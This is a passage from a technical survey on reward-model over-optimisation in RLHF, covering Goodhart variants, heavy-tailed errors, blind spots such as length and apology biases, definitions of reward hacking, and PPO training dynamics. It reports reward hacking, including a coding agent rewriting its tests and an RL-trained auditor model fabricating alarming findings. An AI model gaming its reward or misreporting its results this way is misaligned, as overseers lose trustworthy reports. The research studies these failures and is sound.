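The fitted curves have two free parameters, so they test the shape of the growth but not the size of the limit. The curves also fit even though the experiments broke the theory's assumptions. On each of the four prompts that the researchers examined, gold scores were not normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side. More importantly, the theory assumes that labels give no information about answers outside the comparisons. All the evaluation prompts were new, so the theory, taken literally, predicts almost no gain. The gains came from the reward model generalising, which the theory represents only through the number p. The experiments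 included no PPO run and no human labels. The alternative to best-of-n was to reweight the same 8,192 answers using the formula for the ideal policy, so every answer still came from the reference policy.

### When extreme errors are not rare enough

All these limits rely on extreme values being very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if a reward model's errors make its scores heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average score at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

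The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of answers scoring above t to c/t, where c is any constant. Those answers score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. The cost is about

KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(S > t) )

where P(S > t) is the probability of such a score under the reference policy. With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases while the gain in score stays at c or more.

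For instance, let the chance of a score above t be 1/t³ for t above 1, and take c = 10. The policy then behaves as follows:

| Threshold t | Chance under the reference policy | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average score | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 1 in a quadrillion | 0.01% | 15 | 0.0024 |

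If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers that score above 1,000 just 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

If true reward is light-tailed, meaning that it has no such extremes, its average doesn't rise in the limit, because a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy must have almost the same average true reward. This part of the result holds even if the errors aren't independent of quality. In the last row of the table, 9,999 answers in 10,000 are ordinary, and the remaining one accounts for the whole rise in the score.

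The formula for the ideal policy also breaks down for a heavy-tailed score, because its normalising constant Z(x), the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference policy, is infinite at every λ. Strictly, this can't happen to a language model, since there are finitely many answers of limited length and so a highest score. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in effect if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. They also point out that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training dynamics determine whether a real run ends up near them.

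By contrast, if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true reward has no upper bound, the ideal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of selection, which keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent of true reward and have much heavier tails, average true quality returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because almost every answer above a very high threshold scores that high because of error. The average can't fall below its starting level, since with independent errors a better answer is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Heavy-tailed independent errors can therefore explain a gain that later disappears, but not policies that end up worse than the reference policy.

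### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with an optimiser designed for attacking language models. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. A better search might have found a string that raised the score more for the same divergence.

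Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They made the tails heavier by raising each score's magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. As the policy moved away from the reference, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The two diverged more clearly at higher powers.

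The transformation keeps every pair of answers in the same order, so it would change neither best-of-n's choices nor the reward model's accuracy on comparisons. A correct ranking is therefore not enough to make a reward safe to optimise with a KL penalty, because the penalty for divergence is subtracted from the score, so the score's size matters as well as its rank.

Tails can also grow heavier during optimisation. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. The attacked model's score kept rising, while a separate reward model's rating of the text rose and then fell. The setting is more artificial than ordinary training, but the result shows that a light tail on ordinary prompts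 is little evidence of how the reward model will score answers that a policy has learned to look for.

### Errors that depend on quality

If the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models were light-tailed, the declines they observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues hypothesize that the errors depended on quality, because the features that earned undeserved points may also have made answers worse. They also allow that the errors in OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than those in the open ones.

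A reward model's error can stop gains in true quality even if it averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds a random error with standard deviation 2 to answers within one standard deviation of average. If only answers above a very high score threshold are selected, nearly all of them are middling answers with large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the selected answers therefore approaches a limit no higher than 1, even though much better answers exist and receive correct scores.

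Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens when quality and error are jointly normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. At a high threshold m on the score,

average true reward ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If true reward varies more than the error, a + c is always positive, and true reward keeps rising with the score. If the error varies more and tends to be high where quality is low, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by a quarter of a point for each point the score rises. It falls from the start, because the relationship is a straight line in a jointly normal model. True reward can rise and then fall below its starting level only if the relationship between error and quality changes as scores increase, as it does when a reward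 model is accurate on familiar answers and systematically wrong on unusual ones.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* obtains a decline by assuming one such change, namely that the reward model overrates answers by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence, at a rate δ. If the same divergence K is used for the policy trained on the proxy and the one that the true reward would have produced, the limit on true gain becomes roughly σ√(2K) − δK. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.25, this limit peaks at 2 standard deviations when K is 8 nats and falls to zero at 32 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of the same form to their best-of-n results. The derivation doesn't explain why overrating should grow this way.

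Heavy tails and dependence together can be worse than either alone. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case of the strong form, where true reward can't go below zero and large errors occur mainly on answers with little true reward. Selecting for high scores then drives average true reward towards zero. In one version, raising an already high score threshold tenfold cuts average true reward a hundredfold. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

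### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are more pessimistic about what lies outside the reward model's knowledge. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and the result is probably terrible. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

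Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/a) · D

Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses, one that succeeds as often as safety requires and one that succeeds about as often as an arbitrary objective would. The factor 1/a appears because the objective must identify a good outcome and also rank the alternatives correctly, since that outcome may be unattainable.

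Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable and the agent should reach an acceptable one 90% of the time. Then D is 8.5 bits. If the agent can't reach any single outcome with a probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 8.5 million bits.

For a language model, an outcome could be a prompt together with its answer. The policy can produce any answer but doesn't control the prompt, so *a* is the probability of the most common prompt. With a million equally likely prompts, the theorem again requires 8.5 million bits, or 8.5 bits per prompt. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so getting this information from labels alone would take at least 8.5 million of them.

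That figure depends on strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent, so that learning one gives no information about another. Real reward models, however, generalise across prompts, and much of the information they use comes from pretraining. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that the required information would often stay large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are independent of which outcomes are attainable, that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent finds the exact optimum. In practice, PPO usually stops far short of the optimum, and developers can collect new comparisons during training.

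Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount improves on the uninformed policy if optimisation is gentle enough. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. It does not guarantee that a particular reward model is such a proxy.

Like Marklund and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues assume independent rewards and limited information, but the true quality of their policy levels off instead of collapsing. The results differ because the two groups make different assumptions about outputs that the designers know nothing about. Aouad and colleagues assume that an unlabelled answer is on average as good as one from the reference policy, so choosing it by mistake does no harm on average. Marklund and colleagues assume that an outcome picked by an arbitrary objective is far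 worse than doing nothing in particular. The milder assumption suits best-of-n with moderate n, which only selects among answers generated by the reference policy. It suits PPO less well the further training moves the policy from the reference, since most possible strings of tokens are worthless as answers.

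## What a blind spot in a reward model is and where it comes from

How much harm optimisation does depends on which answers a reward model overrates. A blind spot is a set of answers that it overrates systematically. Scores have no fixed zero, so overrating needs a point of comparison, and the reference policy's answers provide one. Let r* be the true reward, on the same scale as the score r. For a set B of answers to a prompt,

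excess(B) = (average r in B − average r of all answers) − (average r* in B − average r* of all answers)

where every average weights answers by their probability under the reference policy. B is a blind spot if its excess is positive and its answers have something in common that a policy can learn to produce. Suppose answers to a prompt average 1.0 on both measures, but those that open with an apology score 2.5 and are worth only 0.8. The apologetic answers gain 1.5 points when they should lose 0.2, so their excess is 1.7.

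Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use "blind spot" for places where true quality drops while the proxy reward stays high. The slightly wider definition above also covers decent answers that score too high, because they can displace better ones.

### Other errors and exploits

A reward model's errors act as random noise when no learnable property of an answer predicts them. Best-of-n can still pick an overrated answer by luck, but PPO can't learn anything from these errors that carries over to other prompts.

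Scores can also be too low. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worry more about low scores for simple good behaviours than for complex ones. A policy may show simple good behaviours early in training, when designers are deciding whether to trust the reward, and lose them later. Optimisation is unlikely to find the complex ones anyway. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't happen to solve climate change. Because only differences between scores count, underrating a common kind of answer also makes all the others look better.

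A loophole in a hand-written reward comes from a rule that somebody chose. In one boat-racing game, for example, an agent spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the race track. People can find such a loophole by reading the rule. A reward model has no rule to read, so people usually discover its blind spots only by testing it or after a policy has exploited them.

Tampering means changing the machinery that produces or records the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that holds the score. Wang and colleagues also count it as tampering when a coding agent rewrites the tests for its own program. A policy that exploits a blind spot produces text that the reward model misjudges, without changing the reward model itself. Skalse and colleagues consider the line between tampering and other exploits somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle account for the effects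 of tampering.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising a measure can destroy its relationship with the goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of independent noise in the score, which makes a high score partly luck. A more accurate reward model reduces the effect, but any inexact measure has it, even one without a blind spot.

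Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Suppose the labelled answers have 50 to 300 words and the longer ones are usually better. A reward model that fits a rising line to these data will give a 3,000-word answer a very high score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the fit is too simple but looks accurate over the observed range. Sometimes the relationship itself changes instead, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it. Similarly, extra length would stop improving answers once they were so long that readers gave up on them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the change is abrupt.

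Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a correlation breaks it. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. A policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for interventions, such as training a policy to pad its answers, which breaks the link between length and quality. Picking the longest of several existing answers is only selection, and the longest may well be the most informative.

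Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. The equivalent for a reward model would be a policy that works out how it is being graded and writes answers to mislead the grader. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

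### Where blind spots come from

Some blind spots come from features the reward leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth twice as much. They also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward with missing features can, under certain assumptions, drive true reward arbitrarily low.

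A language model's reward model might not account for whether a cited source exists. This omission does harm when getting that feature wrong improves another that the reward model does score, such as when an invented source makes an answer look more thorough. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score, even though the fabricated one is often easier to produce.

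Other blind spots come from features that correlate with quality only in the training data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested this by adding a misleading prefix to the preference data. A standard reward model trained on the altered data scored lower than one trained on the original data, by 11.4 points on familiar test data and 5.8 points on unfamiliar data.

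Such features also occur without anyone planting them. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences for testing reward models, for surface features that predict the label. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest features concerned the form of an answer, mainly length and formatting, rather than its words. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00 and an odds ratio of 161. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. These results describe the benchmark's data, not any reward model, but a reward model trained on similar data could learn to reward the apology itself, even on prompts where there is nothing to refuse.

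The remaining source is extrapolation to answers unlike any that labellers compared, which ordinary tests of a reward model rarely include.

### Why a low error on the training data is not enough

In *The Perils of Optimising Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Lukas Fluri and colleagues ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They measure the reward model's error as its average distance from true reward over the training data, divided by the range of the true reward. For the policy they use regret:

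regret = (best possible true reward − policy's true reward) / (best possible − worst possible)

Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. The training distribution counts as safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with a regret below L. For a single prompt, the condition that they prove sufficient is

ε < L · (share of the rarest answer in the training data) / √2

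If every possible answer has some chance of appearing in the data, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. But the rarer the rarest answer is, the lower the error must be, and for a language model that answer's share of the data is practically zero. Fluri and colleagues also prove that the condition can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

An invented prompt with three kinds of answer shows why rare answers matter so much:

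| | Share of training data | True reward | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good answer | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre answer | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answer in an odd style | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

Two of the three scores are exactly right. The harmful answer's score is wrong by 2 points, but that answer is so rare that the average error is only 0.002. If a developer tested the reward model on random pairs of different kinds of answer, it would rank 99.6% of them correctly. Yet the policy with the highest score always gives the harmful answer, and its regret is 1. Even an average error of 0.001 would let the harmful answer score as high as the good one. The condition guarantees a regret below 1 only if the average error is under 0.0007.

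A KL penalty prevents this only while it is strong. If the training data come from the reference policy, the formula for the ideal policy gives these results:

| Policy | Share of harmful answers | Average score | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| λ = 1 | 0.3% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| λ = 0.2 | 19% | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| λ = 0.1 | 97% | 1.97 | 0.03 |

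True reward rises at first because the good answer displaces the mediocre one. It then collapses, entirely because of a single overrated answer that made up one in a thousand answers at the start.

Fluri and colleagues prove a version of their negative result for RLHF with a KL penalty. Data drawn from the reference policy are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference policy gives rarely enough. Fluri and colleagues expect language models to meet this condition because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. One example of such a rare bad answer is a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space.

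Collecting different data may not help. Suppose there are 100 harmful styles with no answers in common. In any dataset, at least one of them makes up no more than 1% of the answers. A reward model can overrate that style by the full range of the true reward and still have an average error of no more than 1% of that range.

These worst-case results show that a reward model can have a low error and a disastrous optimum, but not that training will produce one. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. Likewise, nothing in the invented example explains why a reward model would give the odd style 2 points. Experiments are needed to determine whether real reward models have blind spots.

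### Answer length

Length is the best-documented case. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by users' votes, and RLCD has dialogues with synthetic preferences. PPO made answers longer on all three:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
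| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the score gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

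To separate the effect of length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers into 20-token length bands and measured how much the score rose within each band. The WebGPT figure of 2% is based on few answers, because answers from before and after training rarely had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the average length rose only to 120 tokens, and the figure was 15%.

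For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. PPO did about as well with this formula as with the learned reward. The judges were OpenAI models simulating human preferences, and they may favour long answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than PPO with the formula did, 141 tokens against 118, but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive filler and so pushes the policy towards more descriptive answers. Length therefore has some value as a feature, and a correlation between reward and length doesn't by itself prove a blind spot.

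The reward models provide stronger evidence. In all three datasets, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely to be the longer one, yet the scores depended heavily on length. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that neither longer nor shorter answers had an advantage, the correlation between score and length fell to −0.13. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original reward model had apparently learned little about these answers besides their length. Balancing didn't remove the dependence on RLCD, where the correlation only fell to 0.62.

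Newer reward models' scores still correlate with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 on RewardBench2. These are lower than Singhal and colleagues' figures, but the models, data and type of correlation differ, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), researchers have found reward models favouring length independently of content since RLHF was first used on language models.

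The bias doesn't always run in this direction. *reward-lens* (2026) compared pairs of answers that differed in one surface property. Skywork, an open reward model, gave longer versions lower scores, while length barely affected the scores from ArmoRM, another open model. With only three pairs, this is weak evidence at best.

### Formatting and apologies

To study formatting, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type. It also measures how much of an answer repeats words from the question. In *reward-lens*, the reward model Skywork penalised formatting and ArmoRM rewarded it by a similar amount, though on only two pairs. If such differences hold up, policies trained against different reward models will learn different habits.

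The hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark sets style against substance to test directly whether a reward model can judge the quality of answers without relying on surface cues. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents two versions of a reward model designed to resist length and formatting biases, which got 60.4% and 59.2% of these comparisons right. That was 2 to 3 points better than before, but guessing would give 50%. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists further biases in state-of-the-art reward models, including preferences for answers in a certain position, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details.

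The most dramatic and least well documented case comes from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed. Huang and colleagues report this only in a figure caption, without saying how often the policy apologised or how its scores changed. Their main experiments used GRPO and a related algorithm, RLOO, instead of PPO. The reward model's preference for apologies is consistent with the apologetic refusals in RewardBench2's safety data, but nothing shows that it learned from such data.

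Another of their measurements supports the idea that overrated answers have something in common. They sorted answers by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model, then compared the policy's internal representations of them. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. Because the policy represents the two groups so differently, it could plausibly learn to produce more of the exploiting answers.

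### Two definitions of reward hacking

A blind spot is a property of the reward model, whereas reward hacking is something that a policy does. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and S(π) its average score. The true reward and the score form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ with

S(π) < S(π′) but J(π) > J(π′)

Going from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the true reward. The definition applies whether or not training would ever make that move.

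Almost every reward is hackable in this sense. Suppose the cleaning robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. But if it can also choose at random, cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary their probabilities freely, two reward functions avoid this conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Language models are policies of this kind, so any useful reward model with an imperfect ranking is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", partly because it treats underrated behaviour the same as overrated behaviour.

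Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that depends on a base policy, which in RLHF is the reference policy. It has two conditions:

1. Score and true reward are positively correlated over the base policy's answers. Otherwise the score was never a reasonable proxy.
2. A policy optimised for the score has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

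Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings, including RLHF with a gold reward model. There, the base policy's true reward was 16.37. Training on a smaller reward model lowered it to 9.16 without a penalty and raised it to 16.81 with the best KL penalty, so only the run without a penalty counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

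The two definitions give different verdicts on length. Imagine a reward model that gives 0.01 points per token, and four policies:

| Policy | Average tokens | Score | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base policy | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fuller answers | 150 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Padded answers | 230 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Extremely long answers | 500 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The reward is hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because padded answers score higher than the fuller ones but are worse. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the policy with padded answers isn't hacking, because it still beats the base policy. Only the policy with extremely long answers counts as hacking, provided that longer answers from the base policy tend to be better. Over-optimisation can therefore begin well before a policy meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

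Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment seems to fall in this gap. PPO more than doubled the length of answers and hardly raised the score at equal length, but the simulated judges still preferred the trained policy 58% of the time. If the judges' preferences stand for true reward, no hacking occurred by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. But if the judges also overrate length, true reward could have fallen below its starting level without the experiment detecting it.

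## How policy optimisation finds a blind spot

PPO raises the probability of answers that score higher than expected. The update is the same whether an answer deserves its score or got it through an error in the reward model, so overrated answers can become more likely just as good ones can.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a reward model overrates answers that cite an invented source, and the policy writes such an answer once in 1,000 tries. Training then goes like this:

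1. The policy cites an invented source by chance. A batch of 512 answers has a 40% chance of containing at least one case.
2. The reward model gives that answer 2.5, where the value function had predicted 1.5. The advantage is +1.
3. PPO makes the tokens of that answer more probable, including those of the citation. All answers depend on the same network parameters, so invented sources can become more likely on other prompts too.
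4. Later batches contain more invented sources. PPO reinforces them more often, and their share grows faster.
5. The value function learns to expect higher scores. Ordinary answers that score 1.5 now fall below expectation, and PPO makes them less probable.

The share of answers with an invented source stops growing when nearly every answer contains one, because an invented source then no longer lifts an answer's score above the others. It also stops when the KL penalty for moving further from the reference model outweighs the extra score.

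The policy can find a blind spot without intending to, or even representing that a reward model exists. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in a similar way, through selection among chance variants. Some recent models do reason about what their grader rewards.

The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, by the alignment research group Geodesic, describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer". Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, a question that people have mostly debated qualitatively.

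In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. One reward measured how concerning an investigation's findings were, and another was pass or fail on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

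### A three-answer example

Gans (2026) illustrates the effect in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* with a prompt that has three possible answers. The version here keeps Gans's probabilities and true qualities but simplifies the error. Each score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus an undeserved bonus of 0.4 for answer C.

| | Reference policy | True quality | Score |
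| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Answer B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Answer C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the reference policy's answers, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.82, so the reward model looks good. The exponential formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives these results:

| | Reference | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
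| Answer A | 49% | 78% | 75% | 14% |
| Answer B | 49% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Answer C | 2% | 9% | 23% | 86% |
| Average score | 0.454 | 0.525 | 0.559 | 0.626 |
| Average true quality | 0.743 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.471 |

At λ = 0.1, most of the improvement comes from A replacing B, and the reward model ranks those two correctly. Once B has almost disappeared, the score can rise much further only if C replaces A. Each percentage point that moves from A to C raises the average score by 0.001 and lowers the average true quality by 0.005.

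The smaller the error, the more optimisation it takes to do harm. In Gans's own version, the scores for A, B and C are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so C leads A by only 0.02. True quality is still 0.85 at λ = 0.02 and drops below its starting level only when λ is under about 0.008. In both versions, though, true quality falls to C's 0.4 as λ approaches 0.

The formula describes where training ends for a given penalty, but not how PPO gets there. It multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same score by the same factor, even if one is common and the other is one in a billion. But PPO can directly reinforce an answer only after the policy has produced it.

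### Which answers gain probability

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses the path training takes for a policy much simpler than a language model. The policy has one prompt and a finite list of answers, and a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector φ(y), describes each answer y. The answer's logit is the inner product of φ(y) with the trainable parameters θ, and its probability is proportional to e^logit. Training follows the exact gradient of the average score in infinitely small steps, without clipping or a KL penalty.

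The gradient is the sum of π(z)·A(z)·φ(z) over all answers z, where A(z) is the score of z minus the policy's current average score. Taking the inner product with φ(y) shows how the logit of y changes:

rate of change of y's logit = π(y)·A(y)·‖φ(y)‖² + sum over other answers z of π(z)·A(z)·⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

The term before the sum is the answer's own effect. It contains π(y) because training reinforces an answer in proportion to how often the policy gives it, which creates the feedback loop. The sum is the effect of all the other answers. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is positive when two answers have similar features, so y gains when similar answers do well.

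If no two answers share features, the sum is zero and a rare answer has to grow by itself. With a steady advantage, its relative growth rate is roughly proportional to its probability. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore takes about ten times as long as going from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, and each doubling takes about half as long as the one before.

This gives the three-answer example a different course. At the start, C's advantage is 0.186 and A's is only 0.086. But A is more than 24 times as common, so its logit rises 11 times as fast. With unrelated features of length 1, a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, the equation gives approximately this course:

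| Step | Share of A | Share of C | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50 | 91% | 1.3% | 0.87 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.89 |
| 1,500 | 97% | under 3% | 0.89 |

C's share then passes 50% at around step 1,750 and 90% fewer than 100 steps later, while true quality falls towards 0.4. For well over 1,000 steps before that, the policy looks good and stable. In this idealised case, good results late in a run are therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no blind spot.

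### Harmless, harmful and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues used the equation to classify errors in a reward model by how they affect the growth of true reward.

A reward model's error in scoring an answer is usually harmless if the score is still below the policy's starting average. The answer then has a negative advantage, so its own contribution to the update lowers its logit, however large the error. The average score never falls in this setting, so the advantage stays negative. However, the error can do harm if the answer is really the best one available, and the answer can still gain probability if it shares features with high-scoring answers.

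Errors on very improbable answers are harmless too, at least for a while. Imagine training one copy of a policy on the reward model's score and another on the true reward, where the two rewards differ only on a set of misjudged answers. Up to time T, the probabilities that the two copies give to any set of answers differ by at most ε, provided that

starting probability of the misjudged answers ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

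Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature vector. The result holds even with exact gradients, where every answer contributes to every update, so it does not depend on training rarely sampling improbable answers.

A reward model error is harmful if a bad answer scores higher than the best one, since maximising the score can then lead to reward hacking. A smaller error can also do harm. Suppose a bad answer scores above average but below the best answer, and the policy gives it much more often than the best one. The bad answer's probability then grows first. Once the policy gives it almost every time, the average score is close to its own, so it has almost no advantage. Training then stalls because every other answer is too rare to have much effect.

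The policy can stall in the same way on a mediocre answer that is scored correctly. Underrating that answer can therefore help, because the policy then moves straight to the best answer. Let p be the starting probability of the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, training on correct scores takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time to get close to the best possible reward. If the reward model scores the mediocre answer as badly as the worst ones, training takes at most on the order of 1/p.

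The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks, but the proven ratio between them grows slowly. Ignoring constants, that ratio is p^(−1/13), which is about 3 for a one-in-a-million answer. The real delay may be longer, because p^(−14/13) is only a lower bound.

The correct scores vary more at the start, so the difference there isn't explained by low variance, which Razin and colleagues had shown to slow training. The variance of the correct scores collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer.

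### Experiments on stalling

In simulations with unrelated features, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. With these correct scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. When they changed the mediocre answer's score to −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer. The rarer the best answer was at the start, the longer the policy stalled. Training on sampled answers instead of exact gradients produced similar trends.

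Another set of simulations varied how similar the features of the best and mediocre answers were. The policy always started by giving the best answer 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and the others 45%. The logit equation gives the starting rates in this table:

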